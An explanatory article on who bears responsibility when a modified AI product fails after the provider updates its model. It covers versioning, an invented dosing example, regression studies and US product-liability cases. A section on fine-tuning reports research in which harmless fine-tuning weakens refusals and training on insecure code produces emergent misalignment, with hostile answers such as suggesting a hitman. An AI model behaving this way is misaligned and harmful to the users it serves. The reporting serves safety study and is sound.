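# Who answers when a modified AI system fails after its provider updates it

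## What happens when a modified AI system meets its provider's update?

Many companies take a general-purpose AI model built by another company, adapt it to a trade such as insurance or nursing, and sell the result under their own name. The company that built the model keeps updating it. If the adapted product fails soon after an update, each company can blame the other's changes. Who is responsible depends on safety regulation, the law of compensation and the contract between the two companies, which do not always lead to the same answer.

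### The parties

The original provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, makes the model and can issue new versions of it. The base model is the model as the provider supplies it. An integrator is a company or person that adapts the base model and uses or sells the result. The user operates the finished product, and the injured person is anyone the failure harms. The injured person may be a patient, job applicant or passer-by who has never used the product and usually has no contract with the provider or the integrator.

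These roles can overlap, as when a hospital builds a tool for its own wards and is both integrator and user. The chain can also be longer. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys software for screening job applications. The vendor replaces the software's underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the screening changes. The retailer has changed nothing, and the vendor has only passed on a third company's model. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

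### How integrators modify a model

Any change the integrator makes is a downstream modification. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank these changes by how heavily they customise the model. At the low end, the integrator only writes instructions that are sent to the model with each request. It can also adjust settings such as temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of words is. With retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in the integrator's own documents, and the model bases its answer on them.

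Fine-tuning goes deeper because the integrator trains the model further on new data, which usually alters its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Distillation goes further still. A company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and Hacker and Holweg generally treat the result as a new model.

A light modification can still be dangerous. In one of their hypothetical cases, an industrial maintenance assistant puts workers at risk by retrieving outdated manuals, even though its base model is unchanged. Their ranking also omits tool wrappers, the software that feeds a model inputs, reads its outputs and acts on them. A wrapper changes nothing inside the model, but it can determine whether the model's output leads to a payment, a deleted file or a dose of medicine.

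### How updates arrive

An upstream update is any change the original provider makes to the model or service after the integrator has built on it. Most commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's computers. The integrator's software sends each request over the internet with the name of a model, and the provider controls which model that name refers to.

A provider can change the model behind a name without changing the name. Google offers model names ending in "latest" and says that such a name "will get hot-swapped with every new release". It promises two weeks' notice by email, but only for breaking changes, which in software usually means changes that stop existing programs from working. A change in how the model writes numbers might well not count. According to its change log, Google switched the name gemini-flash-latest to a preview model in January 2026 and to a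 different model in May.

Integrators can protect themselves by version pinning, which means fixing their system to one version so that it changes only when they choose. The protection this gives varies. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and to release every new version under a new ID. It adds that the systems around the model, including its safety classifiers and the logic that selects words, can still change, and that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

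Google's practice in late 2026 gave less protection. It advises most production applications to use a specific stable model, and it released one, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on August 13. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it deprecated that model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An integrator that had followed the advice and done nothing since ended up on a different model. Google gave more warning for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with notice on November 2 and the switch on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that collects software announcements. The replacement no longer accepted the settings that control randomness, so integrators also lost one way of modifying their systems.

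Other providers let an old version run until a fixed date and then switch it off. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models, though as little as two weeks for previews, and reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In June 2026 it announced that it would shut down the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. The integrator then has half a year to test the replacement but cannot keep using the old version after the shutdown date.

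A model's retirement is harder on integrators that have fine-tuned it. OpenAI keeps a fine-tuned model available only as long as its base model, so the integrator loses both at once. The integrator would normally repeat the fine-tuning on a newer base model, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs there.

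Some companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If an integrator runs its own copy, nobody else can push changes to it. The original provider can release a better version or announce that the old one has a dangerous flaw, but the copy stays the same until the integrator replaces it. The integrator therefore avoids surprise updates but doesn't get automatic fixes. If the integrator instead rents the same published model from a hosting company, that company can again change which model it serves under that name.

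### An invented example: the dosing assistant

In the following invented case, a small software company, the integrator, sells a dosing assistant to home-care agencies. A carer types in the patient's details and the prescription, and the assistant gives the amount to administer. It runs on a hosted model that the integrator has not fine-tuned. The integrator has instructed the model to state each dose in milligrams, and has built a wrapper that finds the dose in the model's reply and shows it in large type on the carer's screen.

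The wrapper finds the dose by searching for one or more digits, optionally followed by a decimal point and more digits, and then "mg". For months the model writes "0.5 mg", and the wrapper extracts 0.5. The provider then moves to a new version, which writes ".5 mg". The search pattern must start with a digit, so the wrapper skips the decimal point and extracts 5. The carer gives ten times the intended dose, and the patient is hurt.

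The software is imaginary, but people have long misread doses this way. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) lists ".5 mg" as an error-prone dose designation because people who miss the decimal point read it as 5 mg. It recommends writing "0.5 mg" instead. *Medication errors* (2001) describes the death of a nine-month-old girl after a physician ordered ".5 mg" of morphine. A unit secretary reportedly missed the decimal point and copied the order as "5 mg", and a nurse gave that dose twice.

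The failure in the invented case is a regression, the software engineering term for something that worked before an update and failed after it. It is also an interaction failure, meaning that it required both the modification and the update. The wrapper displayed the right dose with the old version of the model, and without the wrapper the carer would have seen the new version's ".5 mg", which is correct but badly written.

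The provider can argue that its model gave the right number and that a competent integrator would have tested the wrapper on different ways of writing a decimal, or made it reject any dose above a safe limit. The integrator can answer that its product worked until the provider changed a part of it, and that safety bodies have long warned against writing doses as ".5 mg". Google Cloud's guidance for customers moving to a new Gemini version partly supports both. It warns that changes in the model's output are hard to predict without testing, which shows why testing is needed but also implies that the integrator could hardly have foreseen this particular change.

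How much chance the integrator had to test depends on the way it obtained the model.

| How the assistant obtains the model | When ".5 mg" can first appear | Who sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| A "latest" name | The day the provider points the name to the new version | The provider |
| A fixed name that the provider later redirects | The day the redirection starts | The provider |
| A dated version with a shutdown date | The day the integrator moves to the new version; if it never moves, the assistant stops working at shutdown | The integrator, within the provider's deadline |
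| Weights on the integrator's own computers | The day the integrator installs the new version, if it ever does | The integrator |

### Three questions that are easily confused

People who ask who is responsible for the overdose may be asking who had to comply with safety rules, who must compensate the patient, or who bears the cost once the two companies have settled with each other.

Safety rules apply before anyone is hurt, and a regulator enforces them. Whether a company has followed them is a separate question from whether its product has injured someone. For the dosing assistant, the compliance questions are whether the product still meets the requirements that applied when it went on sale, and which company has to check this after the model changes. In Schnurr's example of the recruitment software, the vendor may have to repeat the formal assessment it carried out before sale, depending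 partly on whether that assessment anticipated a change of model. Under the EU's AI Act, an integrator can also take on a provider's duties if its own changes are substantial enough.

The AI Act does not regulate compensation. Hacker and Holweg point out that small companies have lighter duties under the Act, but their liability to people they injure generally does not shrink with their size. Even so, the two scholars expect courts to look to the Act's requirements when deciding how careful a company should have been.

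An injured person can usually bring one of two main kinds of claim. The first is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. The patient would have to show, for instance, that a careful integrator would have retested the wrapper, or that a careful provider would have warned its customers about the change in format. Hacker and Holweg note that the claimant typically has to prove fault, which can be impossible for an individual when several companies contributed to the product.

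Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it took every reasonable care. In product claims, the injured person still has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. Broadly, a product has a defect when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, whether because of its design, a manufacturing mistake or a missing warning. By that standard the dosing assistant as a whole is clearly defective, but it is much less clear that the base model is, since the amount in its output was correct.

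If more than one company is liable for the same injury, many legal systems apply joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the whole loss from any one of them. Suppose the patient's loss is €100,000 and a court considers the integrator 70 per cent responsible and the provider 30 per cent. The patient can collect the full €100,000 from the provider without waiting for the two companies to agree on their shares. The provider can then claim €70,000 from the integrator, which lawyers call recourse. If the integrator is bankrupt, the provider bears that €70,000 as well.

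Each party's final share of the loss can therefore be quite different from what it paid the patient. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants and discriminates against some of them. If the unmodified base model already discriminated in the same way, they argue, the original provider, the integrator and the company using the chatbot should all be liable to the applicant, but the last two should be able to recover everything they paid from the original provider.

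Between companies, the contract also matters, especially any warranty. A warranty is a promise about the quality or performance of what a seller supplies. The seller may make it expressly, or the law may add it to the sale. A buyer that receives less than the seller promised can claim for the shortfall, usually without proving carelessness. The home-care agency could look for such a promise in its agreement with the integrator, and the integrator could look for one in the provider's terms, though a commitment there to keep writing "0.5 mg" would be unusual.

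## How do updates break modified systems?

The dosing assistant broke because its wrapper could read a dose written as "0.5 mg" but not as ".5 mg". Updates can also make the integrator's instructions work less well, spoil its fine-tuning, and affect products that never use the updated model directly. Researchers have measured most of these effects. The harm an update does often depends on what the integrator has built.

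### A change in the format of replies

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 50 recent programming problems, asked for "the code only" and submitted the unedited responses to an online judge that runs programs and checks the results. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

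The programs had improved, but the June version put formatting marks before and after the code, like those chat windows use to display it neatly, and the judge could not run them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. In a simpler test, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time, but the June version complied only 0.5% of the time because it capitalised the first letter of its answers. A human reader would hardly notice, but a wrapper that checks for "[yes]" would reject almost every reply.

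The first version of the paper did not test whether the code was correct once the marks were removed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They argued that ability comes mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training, while providers regularly use cheaper fine-tuning to change behaviour, meaning how the model responds to a particular request. They also criticised a test that asked whether numbers were prime, because every number in it was. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing.

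The revised paper added composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, roughly what guessing would achieve. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, many of which are even and therefore easy to rule out. Most of the drop also appeared only when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, which the June version largely did not follow. Without that instruction, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 51.0%. Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

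When companies argue about blame, a provider can truthfully say that its new version is as capable as the old one even if a customer's product no longer works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software built on a model might break when the model's behaviour changes.

An update can also help a wrapper. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for writing software around language models. The program expected replies in a fixed form. In one case, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but put it in another form, and the program returned only an error saying it could not read the reply. No update caused this failure, because the wrapper was already incompatible with that version of the model. Overall, the share of GPT-4's answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's share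 fell by almost nine percentage points.

Updates still caused format problems in 2026. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. A third of the questions tested whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on these questions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under looser marking that forgave small differences in format. Nearly all of the loss was therefore in exact compliance, which most wrappers rely on.

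### Instructions written for the old version

Instructions can stop working even when the format stays the same. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how this happened to their company's product, Tursio, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. The company built it on a version of GPT-4 in 2023 and wrote instructions that passed all of its tests. When OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown, the company moved Tursio to GPT-4.5-preview, and when OpenAI withdrew that too, to GPT-4.1. The old instructions passed 97.3% of the tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

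Some of the failures on GPT-4.5-preview were about format, such as stray remarks that Tursio's software could not interpret. GPT-4.1 failed for a different reason. Tursio's old instructions were short and left the model to fill in the gaps, but GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and infers less, as OpenAI warned in its guide to the model. For example, when given a question about a trend "over time", it failed to put the results in order. GPT-4.1 passed every test after Tursio wrote longer instructions with formatting rules, worked examples and an explicit request to infer what the user had left unsaid.

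Both sides contributed to this failure, since the old instructions had worked on the old model and the new model worked with new instructions. Tursio could make the repairs without OpenAI's help, and its large test suite showed where they were needed. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) estimates that providers force companies to change models about every 12 months. It cautions that a company testing a new model with its old instructions may get a poor result because of the instructions rather than the model.

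Updates are especially likely to break requirements that the integrator never wrote down. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each set of instructions they tested stated only ten of a task's requirements. The models still met the unstated ones with at least 98% accuracy in 41% of cases.

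Updates changed how well the models guessed unstated requirements. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance with 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One small update to GPT-4o made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. In the dosing assistant, the integrator told the model to answer in milligrams but did not mention a zero before the decimal point, so the safe format was an unstated requirement that the old version happened to meet. Listing every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because the models' accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the instructions grew longer.

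The same update can damage one integrator's product and improve another's. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. They kept two sets of grading instructions fixed and changed only the model. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM turns the query into a list of questions and has the model judge how well the passage answers each one. The table gives the share of grades that exactly matched those of human assessors on test collections from 2019 and 2020.

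| Instructions | Test collection | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA | 2019 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| UMBRELA | 2020 | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| EXAM | 2019 | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| EXAM | 2020 | 50.4% | 51.4% |

A provider that tested GPT-5 mini only with EXAM would see an improvement, while a customer using UMBRELA would see a collapse. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers repeated part of the experiment three times with Google's Gemini models, the share of exact matches varied by less than 0.1 points.

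### Better on average, worse on some questions

An update that raises a model's average score can still make it worse for an individual user. In Xu and Wu's experiment, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a set of very hard mathematics problems but did reliably worse on 6% of them. They counted a problem as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. All nine of their comparisons, one for each upgrade and type of question, showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. When they shuffled the results between the two models 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, they found no such changes.

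Model developers can miss unusual cases too. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that, before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases where usage was much higher.

Integrators would benefit from knowing in advance which answers an update will make worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in successive versions of openly published models and found none that worked best in every case. The model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, the difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to the same words was more often useful.

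Sending the riskiest questions back to the old model also worked as a demonstration. An integrator that uses a hosted model would find this hard to copy, because the risk signals depend on internal data that such services do not expose, and the provider may already have shut down the old version.

### Moving a fine-tuned model to a new base

Integrators often fine-tune a model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights alone. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, one layer of the adapted model computes

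Wx + BAx

where x is the layer's input, W is the provider's large table of weights, and A and B are much smaller tables that the integrator's training produces. The training chooses A and B to correct the output of W. If the provider's update replaces W with a different table W′, the old adapter gives W′x + BAx, and the correction may no longer suit what it is correcting. If the new version has tables of a different size, the adapter does not fit at all.

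Researchers disagree about how well a modification works after the model is updated. *PortLLM* (2024) argues that an integrator can add the old adapter to the updated model without further training. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights Meta publishes. They imitated a series of updates by training the model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in turn. At every stage, the updated model with the old adapter did worse on a broad knowledge test than the original model with the same adapter, but better than the updated model without one.

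A second experiment combined the old adapter with the changes from the update. Adding both at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy at sorting messages by topic. Giving the adapter more weight and the update less raised accuracy to 77.2%. The old fine-tuning was therefore still useful, but only after careful adjustment. The method also requires both versions of the provider's weights. An integrator that fine-tuned a hosted model never sees those weights, so it would normally have to repeat the training.

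Retraining a modified model after each update takes time and money. ReLoRA's developers estimate that a company with 2,000 adapters, each needing about four hours of training, would use some 8,000 hours of processor time per update. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found a similar burden in developers' code on GitHub. When a provider withdrew a model, developers whose products relied only on instructions added a median of six lines of code to switch to another, while those with fine-tuned models added a median of 693. The 693 figure comes from only 62 cases, and in a smaller sample that people checked by hand the gap was narrower but still large.

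A new base can also limit what further fine-tuning achieves. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Most of the water birds were pictured on water, so a model could rely on the background instead of the bird. The researchers treated the background as a stand-in for a trait such as race or sex. They trained the base models under fairness rules of varying kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned them under separate fairness rules.

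Fine-tuning could undo the fairness of the base model, but only with some loss of accuracy. The stricter the rule on the base, the more accuracy the fine-tuned models lost for a given level of fairness. The kind of rule used for the base also affected the result more than the kind used in fine-tuning. The researchers tested small image models and did not update the base of an existing product. Still, the experiment suggests that when a provider replaces one base model with another, the integrator may be unable to correct some of the effects.

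### Fine-tuning and the provider's safeguards

Before releasing a model, providers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning can weaken this training even if the integrator's data contain nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can be enough. The method of Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues restores many of the refusals by copying the relevant pattern from the base model into the fine-tuned weights.

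Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared models fine-tuned for medicine with their base models. Safety got worse in three families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, and better in a fourth, UltraMedical. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions teaches a model to comply, which can make it less likely to refuse.

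An update can interact with an integrator's fine-tuning to cause a failure. Suppose a provider releases a version that refuses dangerous requests more reliably and, because it tests well, relaxes a separate filter that used to block them. Customers using the base model are no worse off, but an integrator whose fine-tuning weakened the refusals can no longer rely on the filter either. The integrator could run its own filter, but fine-tuning that filter may weaken it too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), further training on harmless data made models built to screen for harmful content let more attacks through.

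Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour far beyond that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers each contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, it also gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as suggesting a hitman to a user unhappy with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

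Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. From these comparisons, the researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered as well as their content.

The rate of harmful answers rose from about 20% with GPT-4o to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. An integrator that tested its fine-tuned GPT-4o and then repeated the same training on GPT-4.1 could have ended up with a much less safe product. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on both models and on two from the Qwen family, and all four became less aligned.

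Few companies would knowingly train a product on insecure code, but they might do so by accident. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or personal finance had a similar effect, and subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. An integrator is also more likely to overlook subtle errors in its own records. However, the paper's datasets contained only wrong answers, and a real company's records would contain far fewer.

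A wrapper can trigger the problem. Betley and colleagues found that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, or as strings of Python code. Wrappers often use such formats, so an integrator that tests its model only in ordinary conversation could underestimate the risk.

### When one system feeds another

An update can also harm a company that has no dealings with the provider. Suppose the home-care agency sends the dosing assistant's doses to another firm's software, which orders the medicine. After the update, the assistant passes on 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg, and the software orders ten times the correct amount. The firm that makes the ordering software has changed nothing and may not know which model the assistant uses.

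Small errors add up when software calls a model many times. Each question to Tursio's product triggers 33 calls on average. If all 33 had to succeed and each failed independently 1% of the time, about 28% of questions would go wrong. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and some calls probably matter less than others, but a slight drop in a model's reliability can still be much more visible in the finished product.

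The second system may be one that measures quality, since many companies use one model to grade the output of another. If the provider updates the grading model, the scores can move even though the product has not changed, and Yu and colleagues show how far. They also cite earlier research by Pozzobon and colleagues on a commercial service that rates how toxic a text is. Updates to that service changed previously obtained results and even the ranking of the models under test.

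Models can also pass on traits through training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it became misaligned, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. An integrator that trains its own model on a provider's output might therefore give that model a fault that the integrator cannot find by reading the data.

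Long supply chains also make results harder to explain. Hopkins and colleagues considered a company that must account for its software's decisions but relies on suppliers to explain their own parts. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. This makes it harder to trace a failure that both an update and a modification contributed to.

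### What developers reported when models disappeared

The most drastic update is a shutdown. Kim collected the notes that developers attach to their code changes and matched them with models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn. In these notes, the developers describe the failures as they experienced them.

An application that identifies dog breeds labelled every picture "Golden Retriever" after the provider withdrew its model. The shutdown caused an error, and the developer's error-handling code hid it from users by returning a fixed answer instead of reporting the problem. Kim found this kind of silent failure in about 8% of the genuine cases. After Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, another developer discovered that their product's AI analysis had been failing unnoticed for weeks.

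Another developer reported that every draft message failed with a "404" (not found) error. The model's shutdown was the direct cause. Nothing in the note suggests that the developer's adaptations contributed, although the developer could have avoided the failure by moving to another model in time. In other cases the developers did move, but the replacement rejected a setting that the old model had accepted, such as temperature, so the failure resulted from the combination of the new model and the old setting.

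Kim estimates that 82% of the genuine moves away from a withdrawn model came after its shutdown date, though fewer of the products may have broken. Two readers classed 40% of a sample of these late changes as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Some applications were probably not in use at the time.

Few developers seem to have checked their products thoroughly after the switch. Only 4.5% of the notes mentioned a set of tests, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checks results. Most developers simply replaced the old model's name with a new one, which gets a product running again but does not show whether its answers are still right.

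## How do US courts and bills treat a product altered after sale?

American courts have long dealt with cases in which a buyer alters a machine and the altered machine injures a worker. The maker usually argues that the product was safe when sold and that someone else made it dangerous. The original provider of an AI model could argue the same about an integrator's wrapper or fine-tuning. Unlike those makers, though, the provider of a hosted model can still change its product after the sale, and in the case of the dosing assistant, the model provider made the last change before the injury.

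### The alteration defence

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many states based theirs on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of legal principles published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars. The section, as quoted in Vargo's *Caveat Emptor*, covers anyone who sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". It applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user without substantial change and the product does so. Courts developed the defence of substantial alteration, or substantial modification, from that condition.

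The New York Court of Appeals' leading account of the defence that a product was altered after sale is Chief Judge Cooke's opinion in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine to Plastic Jewel Parts. A safety gate with a Plexiglas window covered the moulds, and the machine would not run while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which could not pass through the closed gate, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. In 1971 the moulds closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks.

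Reed-Prentice knew that its customer, Plastic Jewel, was cutting holes in the gates of its machines. Its representatives had seen identical machines with these holes at Plastic Jewel's factory shortly before the sale, and Reed-Prentice complained about the holes in a letter but refused to change the design. The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel, but the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, dismissed the case against Reed-Prentice.

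Cooke reasoned that a product must be safe when it leaves the maker's hands, and that the accident could not have happened with the gate intact. Reed-Prentice could foresee the hole, but that did not make it liable, because the buyer had deliberately bypassed a safety feature. Otherwise, Cooke wrote, makers would in effect be liable for every injury involving their products. Cooke accepted that the result could be harsh, since workers' compensation law often bars an injured employee from suing the employer.

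Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, pointed out that the machine could not make Plastic Jewel's product without the hole. The company had bought three such machines before and had cut them in the same way. An expert testified that controls requiring both of the operator's hands would have cost $200 on a $28,000 machine. Fuchsberg would have held Reed-Prentice liable in negligence for supplying a dangerous machine to a buyer it knew would misuse it.

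An integrator that deliberately trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would be in much the same position as Plastic Jewel. Most downstream modifications are less extreme. The dosing assistant's wrapper, for example, does not remove any of the base model's safeguards, and the provider sells access to the model so that customers can build such software.

### When the defence fails

A maker cannot rely on the defence if its safety feature was badly designed. *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) concerned a tractor-driven machine for digging post holes. A farmer had removed its plastic safety shield, which had broken after years of use, and had not bought a $40 replacement. A 16-year-old was helping her stepfather with the borrowed machine when its rotating shaft caught her jacket, and she lost an arm.

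The companies argued that the farmer had altered a safe product. The Court of Appeals disagreed, because the evidence allowed a jury to find that the shield was defective when the companies sold it. An engineer admitted that the shield had sometimes touched the ground during field tests, but nobody had tested whether it could survive such contact. The jury gave 35% of the fault to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 2% to the dealer, 30% to the farmer and 3% to the stepfather. The dissenting judge called this "soak-the-rich fact-finding" and thought the farmer's decision should obviously have protected the companies from liability.

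The two cases are hard to reconcile if the test is what the maker could foresee, because Reed-Prentice knew about the holes and still won. The difference is that Plastic Jewel disabled a working safeguard to suit its production, while the farmer removed one that had already failed.

A maker may also lose the defence if it designed the product to work without the safeguard. The leading example is *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, discussed in an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's online textbook *Products Liability*. A roll of paper fell on a forklift driver whose truck had an easily removable overhead guard. The New York courts held that the maker could be liable if it had purposely built the truck for use without the guard. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service likewise invites customers to change its model,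 so it would struggle to call ordinary fine-tuning an unauthorised alteration.

### The duty to warn survives the alteration

Even if an alteration defeats a claim about a product's design, the injured person may still argue that the maker should have warned about the altered product. New York settled this in a case about a grocery store worker, Luis Liriano, who lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder in 1993, when he was 17. Hobart Corporation had sold the grinder in 1961 with a safety guard but no warning against using it without one. It then learned that many buyers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders. Someone removed the guard from this grinder while Liriano's employer, Super Associated, owned it. Liriano had worked there for a week and had used the grinder only two or three times.

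The trial judge dismissed every claim except failure to warn. The Second Circuit was unsure whether New York law allowed even that claim, so it asked the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the Court of Appeals answered that the claim could survive, explaining that Cooke had set foreseeability aside only for design claims.

The case then went back to the federal Second Circuit, where Hobart argued in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999) that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. The judges replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. Drivers who can see a steep hill gain little from a "steep grade" sign but can benefit from one pointing to a flatter road. Similarly, a worker might know that the grinder was dangerous without knowing that guards existed and that it should be used only with one.

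Hobart also argued that Liriano had not shown that a warning would have prevented the accident. The court held that he did not have to show this at the outset. If a company's carelessness tends to cause the kind of injury that occurred, that is enough to support the claim until the company produces contrary evidence.

The jury attributed 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to Super. At a partial retrial about Liriano's own conduct, a jury assigned him one-third of the fault. If the earlier split applies to the remaining two-thirds, Hobart is responsible for about 3% of the total loss and Super for about 63%. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict but considered the duty to warn a close question.

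In *Cover v. Cohen* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals held that a maker may also be liable for not warning about dangers it learns of from accidents or technical advances after the sale. However, New York courts recognise that some hazards need no warning.

For AI providers, this continuing duty may matter more than the alteration defence. Suppose several customers report that a new model version drops the zero from decimals and that their software is misreading the numbers. Under the reasoning in Liriano's case, the provider would not be excused from warning its other customers just because they use wrappers. A useful warning would also mention an alternative, such as an older version they can still select. But if nobody had reported the problem before the patient was hurt, the claim would depend on whether the provider should have found it.

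### When the product is only a part

A base model is often a component of someone else's product. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component itself is defective. It can also be liable if it takes a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product and the combination is defective. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* adds that a supplier must generally warn only about its own product's risks, not those of the systems that customers put it into.

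A provider that only sells access to a general-purpose model would have a good argument under this rule, but a weaker one if its engineers had helped design the wrapper. The patient could also argue that the model itself was defective, because safety bodies warn against writing ".5 mg" regardless of which software displays it. The provider would reply that its model writes numbers for every purpose and that ".5" is an ordinary way to write the number.

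The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) concerned the opposite situation, in which the customer added the dangerous part to the maker's product. Several companies made pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended, but the companies delivered much of it without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the companies for failing to warn the men.

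The Court considered three possible rules. A foreseeability rule might require a maker to warn about any other product that customers could combine with its own, which the majority thought too costly and likely to overwhelm users with warnings. The majority also rejected the companies' proposal that a maker never has to warn about parts it did not supply, because that rule would protect a maker that knew its product could not work safely as intended.

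The justices held, by six votes to three, that a maker has a duty when its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. A product can require a part because the maker directs customers to add it, or because the product would be useless without it.

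The ruling covers only maritime law, but the Court noted that the highest courts of New York and Maryland had taken a similar approach. The New York case concerned valves that needed replacement asbestos packing from another company, according to the New York Appellate Digest.

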